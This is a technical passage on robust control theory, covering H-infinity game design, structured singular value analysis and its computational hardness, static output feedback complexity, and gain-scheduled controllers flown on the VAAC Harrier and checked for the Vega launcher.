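If the controller sets $u = -Px$, the first square is zero and the right-hand side is never positive. Integrating from rest then gives the bound on the gain for any disturbance the adversary chooses.

As $\gamma$ falls, the penalty on the adversary's disturbance energy shrinks. The last column of the table gives the true gain of the loop with each controller, which is always below the level $\gamma$ the controller was designed for.

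| $\gamma$ | $P$ | Worst disturbance | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 2.41 | none | 1.85 |
| 4 | 2.55 | $0.16\,x$ | 1.77 |
| 2 | 3.10 | $0.77\,x$ | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 4.05 | $1.80\,x$ | 1.37 |
| 1.1 | 12.0 | $9.9\,x$ | 1.09 |
| 1.01 | 102 | $100\,x$ | 1.01 |

Near $\gamma = 1$ the controller holds $x$ close to zero by cancelling the disturbance almost exactly, so the energy of $u$ nearly equals that of $w$. Lowering the gain from 1.09 to 1.01 takes about eight times as much feedback. A real actuator may not be able to deliver that much, and such a fast loop depends on the model at frequencies where the model is probably wrong. Designers therefore often choose a $\gamma$ above the minimum.

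At $\gamma = 1$ the $P^2$ term disappears and the only solution is $P = -\tfrac12$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ both solutions are negative. The one nearer zero gives $u = 0.53x$, which pushes the state away from the target. Its frequency response never exceeds 0.74, so it would appear to meet the specification, but the loop is unstable. Doyle and colleagues describe the same failure in larger systems, which is why they require a nonnegative solution. The threshold also exists in discrete time. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) states it for a plant with several controllers, one of which treats all the others' inputs as an unrestricted disturbance. The resulting game has a finite value, reached by linear feedback, only if the penalty on disturbance energy is large enough.

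### Why the quadratic guess works

The computation was short because the maximisation and the minimisation both keep the guess quadratic. The best reply to a quadratic expression is linear in the state, and substituting that reply back in gives another quadratic. If the plant contained a term $x^3$, the rate of change of $V$ would contain $2Px^4$, which no choice of $P$ could cancel. The value function would then have some other shape, as it does for two aircraft avoiding a collision.

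With $n$ state variables $P$ becomes a symmetric matrix $S$. For a plant $dx/dt = Ax + Bu + B_ww$ with cost matrices $Q$ and $R$, Tedrake derives

$$A^{\mathsf T}S + SA + Q - S\bigl(BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T} - \gamma^{-2}B_wB_w^{\mathsf T}\bigr)S = 0.$$

This is the Riccati equation of the LQR with one extra term, and the $n(n+1)/2$ numbers in $S$ describe the whole value function. The extra term has the opposite sign to the control term, so a suitable solution is no longer guaranteed to exist. When one does exist, the controller can be more sensitive to the choice of objective than an LQR is. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues proved this for a class of linear plants in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026). They used these plants as the simplest model of an AI agent that must carry out many tasks safely.

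The linear form also depends on penalising the disturbance's energy rather than limiting it. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) sets a fixed limit on the total energy over a finite number of steps and allows the plant to start anywhere. The optimal controller is then the usual linear one only inside an ellipsoid around the target. Outside it, the right penalty on disturbance energy depends on the current state, and the controller must find it at each step by minimising a convex function of one variable. This takes little computation, but the resulting policy is nonlinear. Mannini and Rawlings trace the problem to game-theoretic work of the early 1960s that later stalled. In their account, Zames's frequency-domain approach revived the subject but also directed it towards plants that start from rest. That restriction matters after a large disturbance or a large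 change of target, when the plant is far from equilibrium.

### Two Riccati equations and a coupling condition

The controller above measures the state exactly. Usually it receives only noisy measurements, and the disturbance $w$ then includes the sensor noise. Researchers could solve this version by 1984, but the method involved several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce complicated controllers with many state variables. Doyle and colleagues found a much simpler solution. Write the plant as

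$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + B_1w + B_2u,\qquad z = C_1x + D_{12}u,\qquad y = C_2x + D_{21}w,$$

where $z$ collects the signals to keep small and $y$ the measurements. They assume that the cost penalises every control input, that noise affects every measurement, and that both are suitably scaled. A stabilising controller with gain below $\gamma$ exists exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The control equation $A^{\mathsf T}X + XA + C_1^{\mathsf T}C_1 - X(B_2B_2^{\mathsf T} - \gamma^{-2}B_1B_1^{\mathsf T})X = 0$ has a stabilising solution $X \ge 0$.
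2. The estimation equation $AY + YA^{\mathsf T} + B_1B_1^{\mathsf T} - Y(C_2^{\mathsf T}C_2 - \gamma^{-2}C_1^{\mathsf T}C_1)Y = 0$ has a stabilising solution $Y \ge 0$.
3. The largest eigenvalue of $XY$ is below $\gamma^2$.

The one-state plant with $a=1$ shows how they interact. Let the controller measure $y = x + v$, where $v$ is sensor noise that the adversary also chooses and whose energy is also penalized. Both Riccati equations then reduce to the equation for $P$ above, so $X = Y = P$ and the coupling condition becomes $P < \gamma$. At $\gamma = 2$ the solution is $P \approx 3.10$, which is larger than $\gamma$, so no controller keeps the gain below 2. Setting $P = \gamma$ gives $\gamma^2 - 2\gamma - 2 = 0$, so the best achievable gain is $1+\sqrt3 \approx 2.73$, compared with 1 under exact measurement. The LQG controller designed for the same plant with unit noise strengths has a gain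 of about 5.4. Doyle and colleagues expect the coupling condition to fail first in most problems, as it does here.

Because the formulas do not give the smallest $\gamma$ directly, the computer searches for it, as with the norm, raising $\gamma$ when a condition fails and lowering it when all three hold. For the one-state plant, halving the interval from 0 to 5.4 eight times locates the smallest $\gamma$ to within about 0.02.

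The resulting controller has the same structure as LQG, except that the filter's model of the plant also includes the worst disturbance, $\gamma^{-2}B_1^{\mathsf T}X\hat x$, computed from the current estimate $\hat x$. Unlike the LQG filter, this filter depends on what the controller is designed to keep small, because the worst disturbance depends on it too. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the assumed disturbance vanishes and the controller becomes the LQG controller.

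The controller has as many state variables as the plant and its weights combined. In NASA's example, the plant has one and the error weight adds another, so adding a first-order performance weight would give the controller three. An aircraft model with detailed weights on many signals can lead to a much larger controller than the flight computer needs, so engineers may simplify it and check the norm again.

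### How the work grows with the number of states

The standard method for solving a Riccati equation of size $n$ finds half the eigenvectors of a matrix with $2n$ rows. *H Infinity Control*, a page of programming notes, puts the running time at order $n^3$ and the memory at order $n^2$. Doubling the number of state variables makes the computation take about eight times as long, and the search over $\gamma$ multiplies the total time by the number of values tried. This is still a very small computation for an aircraft with a few dozen state variables.

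Cubic growth becomes a problem for very large models, such as those of the temperatures in every room of a large building or the flows in a transport network. With 100,000 state variables, $S$ has about five billion distinct entries. One response is to use faster solvers. *Using LDL^T factorizations in Newton's method for solving general large-scale algebraic Riccati equations* (2024) covers the H-infinity equation, among others. Another is to exploit special structure. *On Closed-form H-infinity Optimal Control and Large-scale Systems* (2019) describes classical design methods as often inadequate at this scale, and derives a simple explicit formula for the optimal controller of a class of plants that includes building temperatures, buffer networks and transport systems. The formula also suits distributed control.

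All of these methods need the model's matrices. Zhang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can also learn robust linear controllers from a finite number of sampled runs.

### What the guarantee assumes

The norm is exact for the linear model, but a real plant is linear only within limits. Zames's original theorem allows nonlinear blocks, so a designer can include some nonlinear behaviour in $\Delta$ and keep the guarantee, as long as its gain is bounded. Not every nonlinearity can be handled this way. Full saturation of an actuator, for example, is a relative error close to 100 per cent. No controller can stabilise an unstable plant under all errors of that size, because one of them is an actuator that does nothing. The guarantee then holds only while the commands stay within the actuator's range, which the designer has to show separately.

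The exactness also depends on treating the error as a single unstructured block, which may mix all its inputs and outputs and shift their phases in any way. On a plant with two actuators, such a block includes errors in which a command to the first moves the second. If the actuators are physically separate, the design protects against plants that cannot occur, and it may sacrifice performance to do so. Most plants have several separate uncertain parts like these. The test can also be too strict when the engineer knows something about the phase. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* gives the example of an error whose phase stays within 30 degrees of zero. The loop may fail the small-gain test even though no such error can destabilise it. In these cases, passing the test still proves stability, but failing it no longer shows that a possible error could destabilise the loop.

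## Engineering benchmarks with several uncertain parameters

An aircraft model's mass, centre of gravity and several aerodynamic coefficients may all be uncertain, and each enters the equations in its own place. The exact test for separate uncertainties like these uses the structured singular value, $\mu$. Computing $\mu$ is NP-hard in general, even though the plant is still linear.

### Errors that stay in their own channels

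As before, let $M$ contain the model and the controller, and let $\Delta$ contain the errors. When the uncertainty is structured, $\Delta$ is block-diagonal, with one block for each uncertain part and zeros everywhere else. A mass or a stiffness is a real number, but neglected dynamics need a complex number or matrix because they can shift a signal's phase. A parameter that enters the equations in several places appears on the diagonal several times.

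At any one frequency, $M$ and $\Delta$ are matrices, and the loop sustains an oscillation if $\det(I-M\Delta)=0$. Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, use the standard definition

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \det(I-M\Delta)=0\}},$$

where the minimum runs over every $\Delta$ with the given structure. If no such $\Delta$ makes the determinant zero, $\mu$ is zero. When the errors have been scaled so that the permitted ones have size at most 1, a loop with a stable $M$ is robustly stable if $\mu$ stays below 1 at all frequencies. For a single full block, $\mu$ equals the largest singular value $\bar\sigma(M)$, and the test is the H-infinity test again.

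Two independent errors are enough to separate the two numbers. Take

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0&10\\0.1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{bmatrix}\delta_1&0\\0&\delta_2\end{bmatrix},\qquad \det(I-M\Delta)=1-\delta_1\delta_2.$$

The determinant is zero only if $\delta_1\delta_2=1$, so at least one error must have size 1 or more, and $\mu=1$. But the gain of $M$ is 10, so the unstructured test guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.1, which is ten times too cautious. That limit comes from an error that feeds 0.1 times the first output into the second input. $M$ then multiplies this signal by 10, which restores its original size. This path doesn't exist if the two errors belong to separate components.

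The same test can also check performance requirements. Adams, Dahdah and Forbes (2025) describe the usual method in *dkpy*, an open-source Python package for such calculations. The method adds a fictitious full block that feeds the performance signals back into the disturbances. If the enlarged loop is robustly stable, the plant meets its performance specification for every permitted error. A problem with one uncertain component and a performance specification therefore already has two blocks.

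### Rescaling the signals

The factor of 10 in the example comes from the choice of units. If we measure the signals in the first channel in units ten times as large, $M$ becomes

$$DMD^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{bmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

which has a gain of 1. The errors do not change, because $\delta_1$ multiplies its signal by the same number in any units. In general, any invertible $D$ that satisfies $D\Delta=\Delta D$ for all permitted errors leaves $\mu$ as it was, so

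$$\mu(M)\;\le\;\min_D\,\bar\sigma(DMD^{-1}).$$

Convex optimisation finds the best $D$ efficiently and gives a safe upper bound on $\mu$. Any destabilising error that a search finds gives an optimistic lower bound. Here $\delta_1=\delta_2=1$ shows that $\mu$ is at least 1, which matches the upper bound, so $\mu$ is exactly 1. Lenssen, Talitckii and colleagues (2025), in *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs*, extended such safe bounds to plants with delays or with states spread out in space, and found them much less cautious than unstructured tests.

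The bounds do not always meet. Consider three separate real errors and

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&-1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \det(I-M\Delta)=1+\delta_1\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_3+\delta_2\delta_3.$$

The determinant is linear in each error, so over a cube of errors of size up to $k$ it is lowest at a corner, where it equals $1-k^2$. This minimum first reaches zero at $k=1$, for instance with errors of 1, 1 and $-1$, so $\mu=1$. Smaller complex errors can also make the determinant zero, for instance when all three equal $j/\sqrt3$, which has size 0.58. The rescaling bound holds for complex errors as well as real ones, so it cannot fall below $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

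For real errors, engineers use a second scaling matrix $G$, which takes into account that a real number cannot shift a signal's phase by a quarter of a cycle. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, gives the condition in the form

$$M^*DM+j(GM-M^*G)\;\le\;\beta^2D,$$

which guarantees $\mu\le\beta$. Here $D$ is positive definite, and $G$ equals its own conjugate transpose and satisfies $G\Delta=\Delta^*G$. If $M$ is the single number $j$, no real error can make $1-j\delta$ zero, and the true $\mu$ is 0. With $D=1$, the condition reads $1-2G\le\beta^2$, so $G=\tfrac12$ brings the bound from 1 down to 0. In the three-error example, $G$ does not help. All the entries of $M$ are real, so if some $G$ satisfies the condition, then $-G$ does too, and so does their average, which is zero. The safe bound stays at 1.73, or 73 per cent above the true value.

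Branch-and-bound can close such gaps. It splits the range of one error in two, computes the bounds again for each half, discards any part that the safe bound proves stable, and keeps splitting the rest. In the three-error example, the safe bound initially guarantees stability for errors up to 0.58. Splitting the range of $\delta_1$ at zero raises this to about 0.70, and further splits bring it closer to the true limit of 1. But the number of parts can double with every additional parameter. Checking all corners instead, which is enough for real matrices with unrepeated real errors, takes 8 determinants for three errors, about a million for twenty and 35 trillion for forty-five.

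### Why no fast exact method is likely

Braatz and colleagues proved that deciding whether $\mu$ reaches a given value is NP-hard if the errors are all real or a mixture of real and complex. They started from a problem already known to be hard, which is to find the largest value of

$$\bigl|x^{\mathsf T}Ax+p^{\mathsf T}x+c\bigr|$$

when each $x_i$ lies between two limits. If the quadratic form curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, it can have a great many separate local maxima, and climbing to one of them says little about the rest.

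To turn this into a control problem, they write each $x_i$ as the midpoint of its range plus $\delta_i$ times half the range's width, where $\delta_i$ is an uncertain parameter between $-1$ and 1. They then connect linear blocks so that an artificial input $d$ passes through the uncertain values $x$, then through $A$, then through $x$ again. With the linear and constant terms added, the output is $d$ times the quadratic expression. The largest gain from $d$ to the output, over all permitted values of the $\delta_i$, is the answer to the original problem. The $\mu$ problem has fewer than four times as many parameters as the quadratic problem, so a fast method for $\mu$ would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

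Toker and Özbay (1998), in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems*, proved that the problem is also NP-hard when all the errors are complex, both for checking a given loop and for designing a controller.

An engineer might settle for an answer that is correct to within a factor of two. Fu (1997), in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, showed that for real errors no fast algorithm can guarantee any factor at all unless P = NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has the form "$x_3$ or not $x_6$ or $x_8$". Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let

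$$y=x_3+(1-x_6)+x_8$$

count how many parts of this clause are true. The product $(1-y)^2(1-y/2)^2(1-y/3)^2$ is zero if $y$ is 1, 2 or 3, and it is 1 if the clause fails. Fu adds up these products for all clauses, together with a term $x_i^2(x_i-1)^2$ for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The sum $f(x)$ is zero for some real $x$ exactly when the clauses have a solution.

Fu then excludes lists of clauses that are satisfied when every variable is false, since these are trivial to solve. For the remaining lists, Fu constructs a matrix $M$ for which $\det(I-\Delta M)=f(x)/f(0)$, with each variable repeated on the diagonal of $\Delta$. Any solution now has at least one variable equal to 1 and none larger, so $\mu$ is 1 if the clauses have a solution and 0 if they do not. An upper bound guaranteed to be within any fixed factor of $\mu$ must be 0 whenever $\mu$ is 0, so computing it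 would solve 3-SAT. For complex errors, however, Fu notes that the rescaling bound exceeds $\mu$ by at most a factor that grows linearly with the size of the matrix.

The difficulty also arises outside control. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026) cites a proof that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a set of real matrices, defined by linear equations on their entries, contains a singular one.

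### How close the bounds come in practice

ONERA collected 36 benchmarks from published studies to find out how well the available algorithms perform on engineering problems. In 29 of them, all the errors are real. The other seven have complex errors or a mixture of real and complex ones. The table shows some of the benchmarks with only real errors. The size of $\Delta$ counts every repetition of a parameter.

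| Benchmark | State variables | Separate parameters | Size of $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Space shuttle | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| Telescope mock-up | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard disk drive | 29 | 23 | 27 |
| Launcher | 30 | 28 | 45 |
| Helicopter | 12 | 4 | 120 |
| Biochemical network | 7 | 13 | 507 |

On the 29 real problems, the best method for finding a destabilising error gradually moves an eigenvalue of the loop towards instability, solving a small optimisation problem at each step to choose the next change in the parameters. It took less than a second on average for 28 of the benchmarks and 47 seconds for the biochemical network. The mean gap between the best optimistic bound and the safe bound was 12.71 per cent. The two bounds agreed for 19 benchmarks, so the gap on the other ten averaged about 37 per cent. ONERA then applied branch-and-bound to those ten, which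 sometimes took a very large amount of computation, and reduced the mean gap over all 29 to 0.95 per cent.

Most of the original gap therefore came from the safe bound, and the quick search had usually found the true worst case already. An engineer can find an example of a dangerous parameter combination with little computation, but guaranteeing that none exists depends on the safe bound and may require the extra computation of branch-and-bound. On the seven complex and mixed problems, an improved search found the exact value every time, in 1.1 seconds on average.

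These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, which concern the most difficult matrices that any structure allows. Fu's matrices encode logical puzzles, in which satisfying most of the clauses gives little indication of how to satisfy the last one. In a physical plant, damping tends to decrease gradually as the parameters move towards a bad combination, which probably explains why a step-by-step search works so well. The benchmarks are limited evidence, though, because they are problems that somebody had already managed to study. None has more than 28 separate parameters, so they do not show how much more computation branch-and-bound would need with a hundred.

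### Frequencies between the grid points

The test requires $\mu$ to stay below 1 at every frequency, but most software computes it only on a finite grid. ONERA warns that the critical frequency is usually unknown, and that missing it can make the loop look safer than it is.

A mass on a spring with uncertain damping shows how serious this can be. Let its characteristic equation be $s^2+0.1(1-\delta)s+1=0$, so that $\delta=1$ removes all the damping. At frequency $\omega$ the equation becomes

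$$(1-\omega^2)+0.1(1-\delta)\,j\omega=0,$$

and for real $\delta$ the only solution at a positive frequency is $\omega=1$ with $\delta=1$. So $\mu$ equals 1 at that single frequency and 0 at all others. On any grid that leaves out $\omega=1$, both bounds are zero, and the engineer would conclude that no change in damping, however large, could destabilise the system.

One remedy is to treat frequency as another uncertain parameter, which makes the problem larger. Another is to compute a safe bound at one frequency, find the interval around it on which the bound remains valid, and continue until the intervals cover the whole range. ONERA used a method of this type for its safe bounds. Adding a small complex part to each real error also helps a search, because it spreads an isolated peak over nearby frequencies.

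### Designing for the structured worst case

So far the controller was given. In $\mu$-synthesis the engineer looks for a controller $K$ that makes the largest $\mu$ over all frequencies as small as possible. Since $\mu$ itself is so hard to compute, the usual method minimises the rescaling bound,

$$\min_K\min_D\;\|D\,M_K\,D^{-1}\|_\infty,$$

where $M_K$ is the loop with controller $K$ and $D$ may vary with frequency. Adams and colleagues set out the standard procedure, called DK-iteration:

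1. Start with $D=I$, which means no rescaling.
2. Keep $D$ fixed and compute the best $K$. This is an ordinary H-infinity problem.
3. Keep $K$ fixed and find the best $D$ at each frequency on a grid.
4. If the bound is still above 1, fit a stable filter to those values of $D$ and return to step 2.

Minimising over $K$ or $D$ is convex when the other is fixed, but minimising over both together is not. The procedure can therefore stop at a point where changing $K$ or $D$ alone does not help, although changing both would. Keivan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free μ-Synthesis*, note that the procedure finds good controllers for many practical problems, but that alternating between the two steps can make the result more cautious than necessary.

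Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Some analysable instances of mu-synthesis* (2012) described the method as "something of a disappointment", with no practical test for whether a solution exists and no proof that any known algorithm converges, and said that engineers had largely turned to other approaches. Keivan and colleagues call the method a cornerstone of robust control. They report that adjusting $K$ and $D$ together often gives better results than DK-iteration, though this too guarantees only a local optimum at best. A controller can be useful without being optimal, and a safe bound can verify it after the design, whichever algorithm produced it. But if the search fails, the engineer cannot tell whether a robust controller exists.

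### Constant gains without a filter

Design can be hard even when the uncertainty set has only one member. Static output feedback has no filter, and so no memory of past measurements. It multiplies the current measurements $y=Cx$ by a constant matrix $K$, so that $dx/dt=Ax+Bu$ becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(A+BKC)\,x.$$

The problem is to decide whether any real $K$ makes this system stable. For some plants none does, such as a frictionless cart whose controller measures only its position. A constant gain then acts like a spring, and the cart either oscillates forever or drifts away. If the controller can measure the whole state, finding a stabilising $K$ takes polynomial time.

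Researchers have studied the general problem since the 1960s. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard if each gain must lie in a prescribed interval, and conjectured that it remains NP-hard without the intervals. Löfberg (2026) proved the conjecture in September, starting from a puzzle called Betweenness. The task is to order the elements in a list of triples $(a,b,c)$ so that $b$ lies somewhere between $a$ and $c$ in every triple.

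Löfberg gives each of the $n$ elements its own feedback gain $x_i$, which acts as its position on a line. For a triple $(a,b,c)$, let $u=x_b-x_a$, $v=x_c-x_b$ and $N=2(n+1)$, and consider the cubic $s^3+a_2s^2+a_1s+a_0$ with

$$a_0=1+N^2(N+u+v),\qquad a_1=N(N+v),\qquad a_2=N+u.$$

A cubic of this form is stable exactly when its coefficients are positive and $a_2a_1>a_0$. Here the last condition simplifies to $Nuv>1$. It can hold only if $u$ and $v$ have the same sign, so $b$ must lie between $a$ and $c$. With three elements, $N=8$. Placing $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 2, 4 and 6 gives $Nuv=32$, and the cubic is stable. Swapping $b$ and $c$ gives $Nuv=-64$, and the cubic is unstable.

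The last step is to combine all these cubics into one plant. Their product is stable exactly when every cubic is, but it contains products of gains, and the characteristic polynomial of a plant with one input cannot contain such products. So Löfberg shifts each cubic to its own frequency band, multiplies them, and drops every term that contains two or more gains. If the bands are far enough apart, the dropped terms are too small to change whether the polynomial is stable. This argument covers only gains of moderate size. To handle larger ones, Löfberg adds another cubic for each gain that is stable only if the gain lies between 0 and $N$, and proves that the combined polynomial is unstable if any gain exceeds $100N$ in magnitude. For $m$ triples, the resulting plant has $6(m+n)$ state variables, one input and $n$ measurements. Some constant $K$ stabilises it exactly when the puzzle has a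 solution.

Other researchers proved the same result independently within weeks. Barkai and Shames (2026), in *On the NP-Hardness of Unconstrained Static Output Feedback Stabilization*, start from the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. They had worked on their construction for about a year when they learned of two AI-assisted proofs. One was Löfberg's, which used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for ideas, numerical checks and review. *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* (2026) starts from 3-SAT and shows that the stabilization problem is hard even for plants with a single measurement.

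In October, Liu (2026) determined the difficulty more precisely in *Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization*. The problem is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for plants with two inputs. Liu also constructs a hard family of plants with one input, which shows that the difficulty is not confined to plants whose stabilising gains are too finely balanced for an engineer to use. If a plant in this family can be stabilised, gains of 1 and $-1$ will stabilise it, and they tolerate errors up to a fixed size however large the plant is.

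Liu also proves that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of gains that independently affect stability is fixed. A plant with two inputs and three measurements has at most six such gains, so the computing time grows as a power of the number of state variables.

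## Linear worst-case analysis on real aircraft and launchers

The H-infinity norm and $\mu$ apply to linear models with fixed coefficients. No single model of this kind fits a whole flight, because a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel and the lift on a wing grows with the square of the airspeed. Engineers have still flown linear robust controllers on a jump jet, the Ariane 5 launcher and a comet probe. They cover the flight with many linear models, prove what they can about each one, and use simulation for whatever the models leave out.

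### Many linear models for one flight

Write the plant as $dx/dt=f(x,u,\rho)$, where $\rho$ is a scheduling parameter such as airspeed or time since lift-off. At each value of $\rho$ the engineer looks for an operating point, meaning a state $x_0$ and a control $u_0$ at which $f=0$ and the aircraft flies steadily. Small deviations $\tilde x$ and $\tilde u$ from it approximately obey the linear model

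$$\frac{d\tilde x}{dt}=A(\rho)\,\tilde x+B(\rho)\,\tilde u,\qquad A=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},\quad B=\frac{\partial f}{\partial u},$$

where $A$ and $B$ hold the derivatives of $f$ at the operating point. A climbing rocket has no steady state, so engineers linearise about its planned trajectory and then freeze the coefficients at chosen instants.

A robust design for one of these models guarantees stability for every linear model in its uncertainty set. For the nonlinear plant with $\rho$ constant, it guarantees only a return to the operating point from sufficiently small deviations, and the theorem gives no bound on their size. For example, the plant $dx/dt=x+x^3+u$ with the controller $u=-3x$ has the linearised loop $dx/dt=-2x$, which recovers from any deviation, but the real loop, $dx/dt=-2x+x^3$, recovers only if $x$ starts between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$.

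Gain scheduling joins the separate designs into one controller, which switches between them or interpolates their gains as $\rho$ changes. Interpolation carries no guarantee, even between two stabilising controllers for the same plant. Suppose the control sets the third derivative of $x$, and the controller is

$$u=-(c\,x+b\,\dot x+a\,\ddot x).$$

For positive gains, the stability test for cubics is again $ab>c$. The gains $a=b=1$, $c=0.5$ pass, and so do $a=b=9$, $c=72$. Their average, $a=b=5$, $c=36.25$, fails. Engineers therefore keep neighbouring designs similar and check the points between them.

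Stability at every intermediate point is still not enough, because each of these proofs holds $\rho$ constant. Consider a lightly damped mass on a spring,

$$\ddot x+0.1\,\dot x+k\,x=0,$$

which is stable for every constant $k>0$. Now let $k$ be 4 whenever the mass moves towards the centre and 1 whenever it moves away. The stiff spring pulls the mass in fast, and the soft one lets it travel far out on the other side. Despite the damping, each swing ends about 78 per cent further out than the last. Raising $k$ while the spring is stretched adds energy, and lowering it as the mass passes the centre removes none.

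If $\rho$ changes slowly enough, this cannot happen. At realistic rates, a proof usually needs an energy-like function that decreases throughout the motion, even when the change caused by $\rho$ itself is included. Linear parameter-varying (LPV) design builds such a function into the computation. Ganet-Schoeller, Desmariaux and Combier (2017), in *Structured Control for Future European Launchers*, knew of no LPV method mature enough for controllers with a fixed structure, so they scheduled step by step. They first designed a controller for the instant of maximum dynamic pressure, when the aerodynamic forces are strongest, then worked forwards and backwards through the flight, starting each search from the neighbouring solution. They interpolated linearly between the results.

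Engineers then test the complete controller in nonlinear simulation, with $\rho$ changing and actuator limits and sensor delays included. Each run covers one trajectory with one set of parameters and proves nothing about other trajectories or parameter values.

### Loop shaping on a research Harrier

The Harrier hovers on jets from swivelling nozzles and flies on its wings at higher speeds, so it responds to the controls very differently in the two modes. Cambridge University worked on a robust controller for it from 1988 to 1993, according to Hyde's *An H∞ loop-shaping design for the VAAC Harrier*. Numerically reliable solutions to the H-infinity problem had just appeared, but they produced controllers with many state variables, and it was unclear how to schedule these controllers across flight conditions.

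The group used a method called loop shaping:

1. Add filters to the plant so that the combination $G_s$ has high gain at low frequencies and low gain at high frequencies, where the model is poor.
2. Write $G_s=N/M$, where $N$ and $M$ are stable and $|N|^2+|M|^2=1$ at every frequency. Allow errors in both, so that the true plant is $(N+\Delta_N)/(M+\Delta_M)$, and find the controller that tolerates the largest combined error $\varepsilon$.
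3. Fly that controller together with the filters.

For several inputs and outputs, $N$ and $M$ become matrices. The largest $\varepsilon$ follows directly from two Riccati equations with solutions $X$ and $Z$,

$$\varepsilon_{\max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda_{\max}(XZ)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, so there is no search over $\gamma$. For the unstable plant $G_s=1/(s-1)$, both equations reduce to $1+2X-X^2=0$. Then $X=Z=1+\sqrt2$ and $\varepsilon_{\max}\approx0.38$, and the best controller is a constant gain of 2.41. This value of $\varepsilon$ guarantees a phase margin of at least 45 degrees and tolerance to gain changes by a factor of 2.2 in either direction.

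This description of uncertainty suits aircraft because it allows a plant to change between stable and unstable. The best controller for $1/(s-0.2)$ tolerates errors up to 0.63, and an error of 0.39 turns this plant into the stable $1/(s+0.2)$. The relative error $G(1+W\Delta)$ used earlier cannot describe such a change.

The flight control law governed the Harrier's longitudinal motion. Modeling this motion takes four state variables for the rigid aircraft (forward speed, vertical speed, pitch angle and pitch rate) and more for the engine, actuators and filters. At each design point, the method guarantees stability for every linear model within $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one. It treats errors in mass, aerodynamics and engine response as a single unstructured error, without a separate range for each.

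Hyde and Glover (1991), in *VSTOL aircraft control system design using scheduled H∞ controllers*, found that a few design points were enough for robustness very close to the optimum, provided that one or more scheduling parameters captured the main nonlinearities. The team first scheduled the controllers by switching between them, as Hyde recalls in *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier*. Hyde and Glover (1993), in *The application of scheduled H controllers to a VSTOL aircraft*, then used the fact that every loop-shaping controller consists of an observer, which estimates the state much as a Kalman filter does, and a feedback gain. Because of this shared structure, the gains at neighbouring speeds correspond to one another and can vary smoothly.

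The linear proof covers neither the scheduling nor the actuator limits. In *Taking H control into flight* (1993), Hyde and Glover treated both as separate problems and had pilots test the result in a flight simulator. The control law then flew successfully on the research Harrier at Bedford, as Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995) reported in *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, and further test flights followed. The flights showed that the scheduled controller worked on a real nonlinear aircraft, but they did not test the guaranteed limits, because a single aircraft is one member of the uncertainty set.

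Loop shaping remains in use. Marques, Stroosma and Theodoulis (2025), in *Design and Simulator Evaluation of a Structured 2DoF H∞ Loop-Shaping Control Law*, applied it to a business jet, using a version that lets the designer reuse controller structures required for certification.

### Checking the Vega launcher

The European launcher Vega flew with a conventional controller that combined proportional and derivative terms with filters for bending in the rocket's body. In *Structured Singular Value Analysis of the VEGA Launcher in Atmospheric Flight*, Simplício, Bennani and colleagues (2016) used $\mu$ to independently check the controller version that flew on mission VV05 on 23 June 2015.

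Vega is unstable in the atmosphere because the aerodynamic force acts ahead of its centre of gravity. Leaving out sideways drift, bending and delays, its pitch angle $\psi$ obeys

$$\ddot\psi=a\,\psi-c\,\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the nozzle angle, $a$ the strength of the aerodynamic moment and $c$ that of the nozzle. If the controller sets $\beta=k\psi+k_d\dot\psi$ with $k_d>0$, the loop is stable when $k$ exceeds $a/c$. The gain also has an upper limit, because too much feedback excites the bending. Vega's engineers sized the nozzle system to keep $a/c$ at or below 0.5.

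The full pitch model, without the controller and the wind, has about 18 state variables: four for the rigid body, eight for four bending modes, four for the nozzle actuator and two for the delay. About twenty quantities are uncertain, and $\Delta$ has size 79 counting repetitions. The ranges include $-25$ to $+30$ per cent for dynamic pressure, $-10$ to $+15$ per cent for thrust and $-40$ to $+40$ per cent for the delay.

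Simplício and colleagues computed $\mu$ with the dynamics frozen at a series of instants during the first 110 seconds. With nominal parameters, the rigid-body gain margin was always above 6 decibels, or a factor of two. But 60 seconds into the flight, at Mach 2.6, both bounds on $\mu$ rose above 1, so some permitted combination of errors makes the model unstable. That combination had higher dynamic pressure and lift, lower thrust, and a centre of pressure further forward of the centre of gravity. At the ends of their ranges, dynamic pressure, lift and thrust alone raise $a/c$ by a factor of $1.30\times1.08/0.90\approx1.56$.

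The finding contributed to a review of Vega's stability requirements, but it is somewhat doubtful. The same combination still had a gain margin of 2.1 decibels on a conventional margin plot. Simplício and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical inaccuracies in the plot. They had also added complex parts of up to 5 per cent to the uncertain parameters, although physical quantities such as thrust and mass have no complex part.

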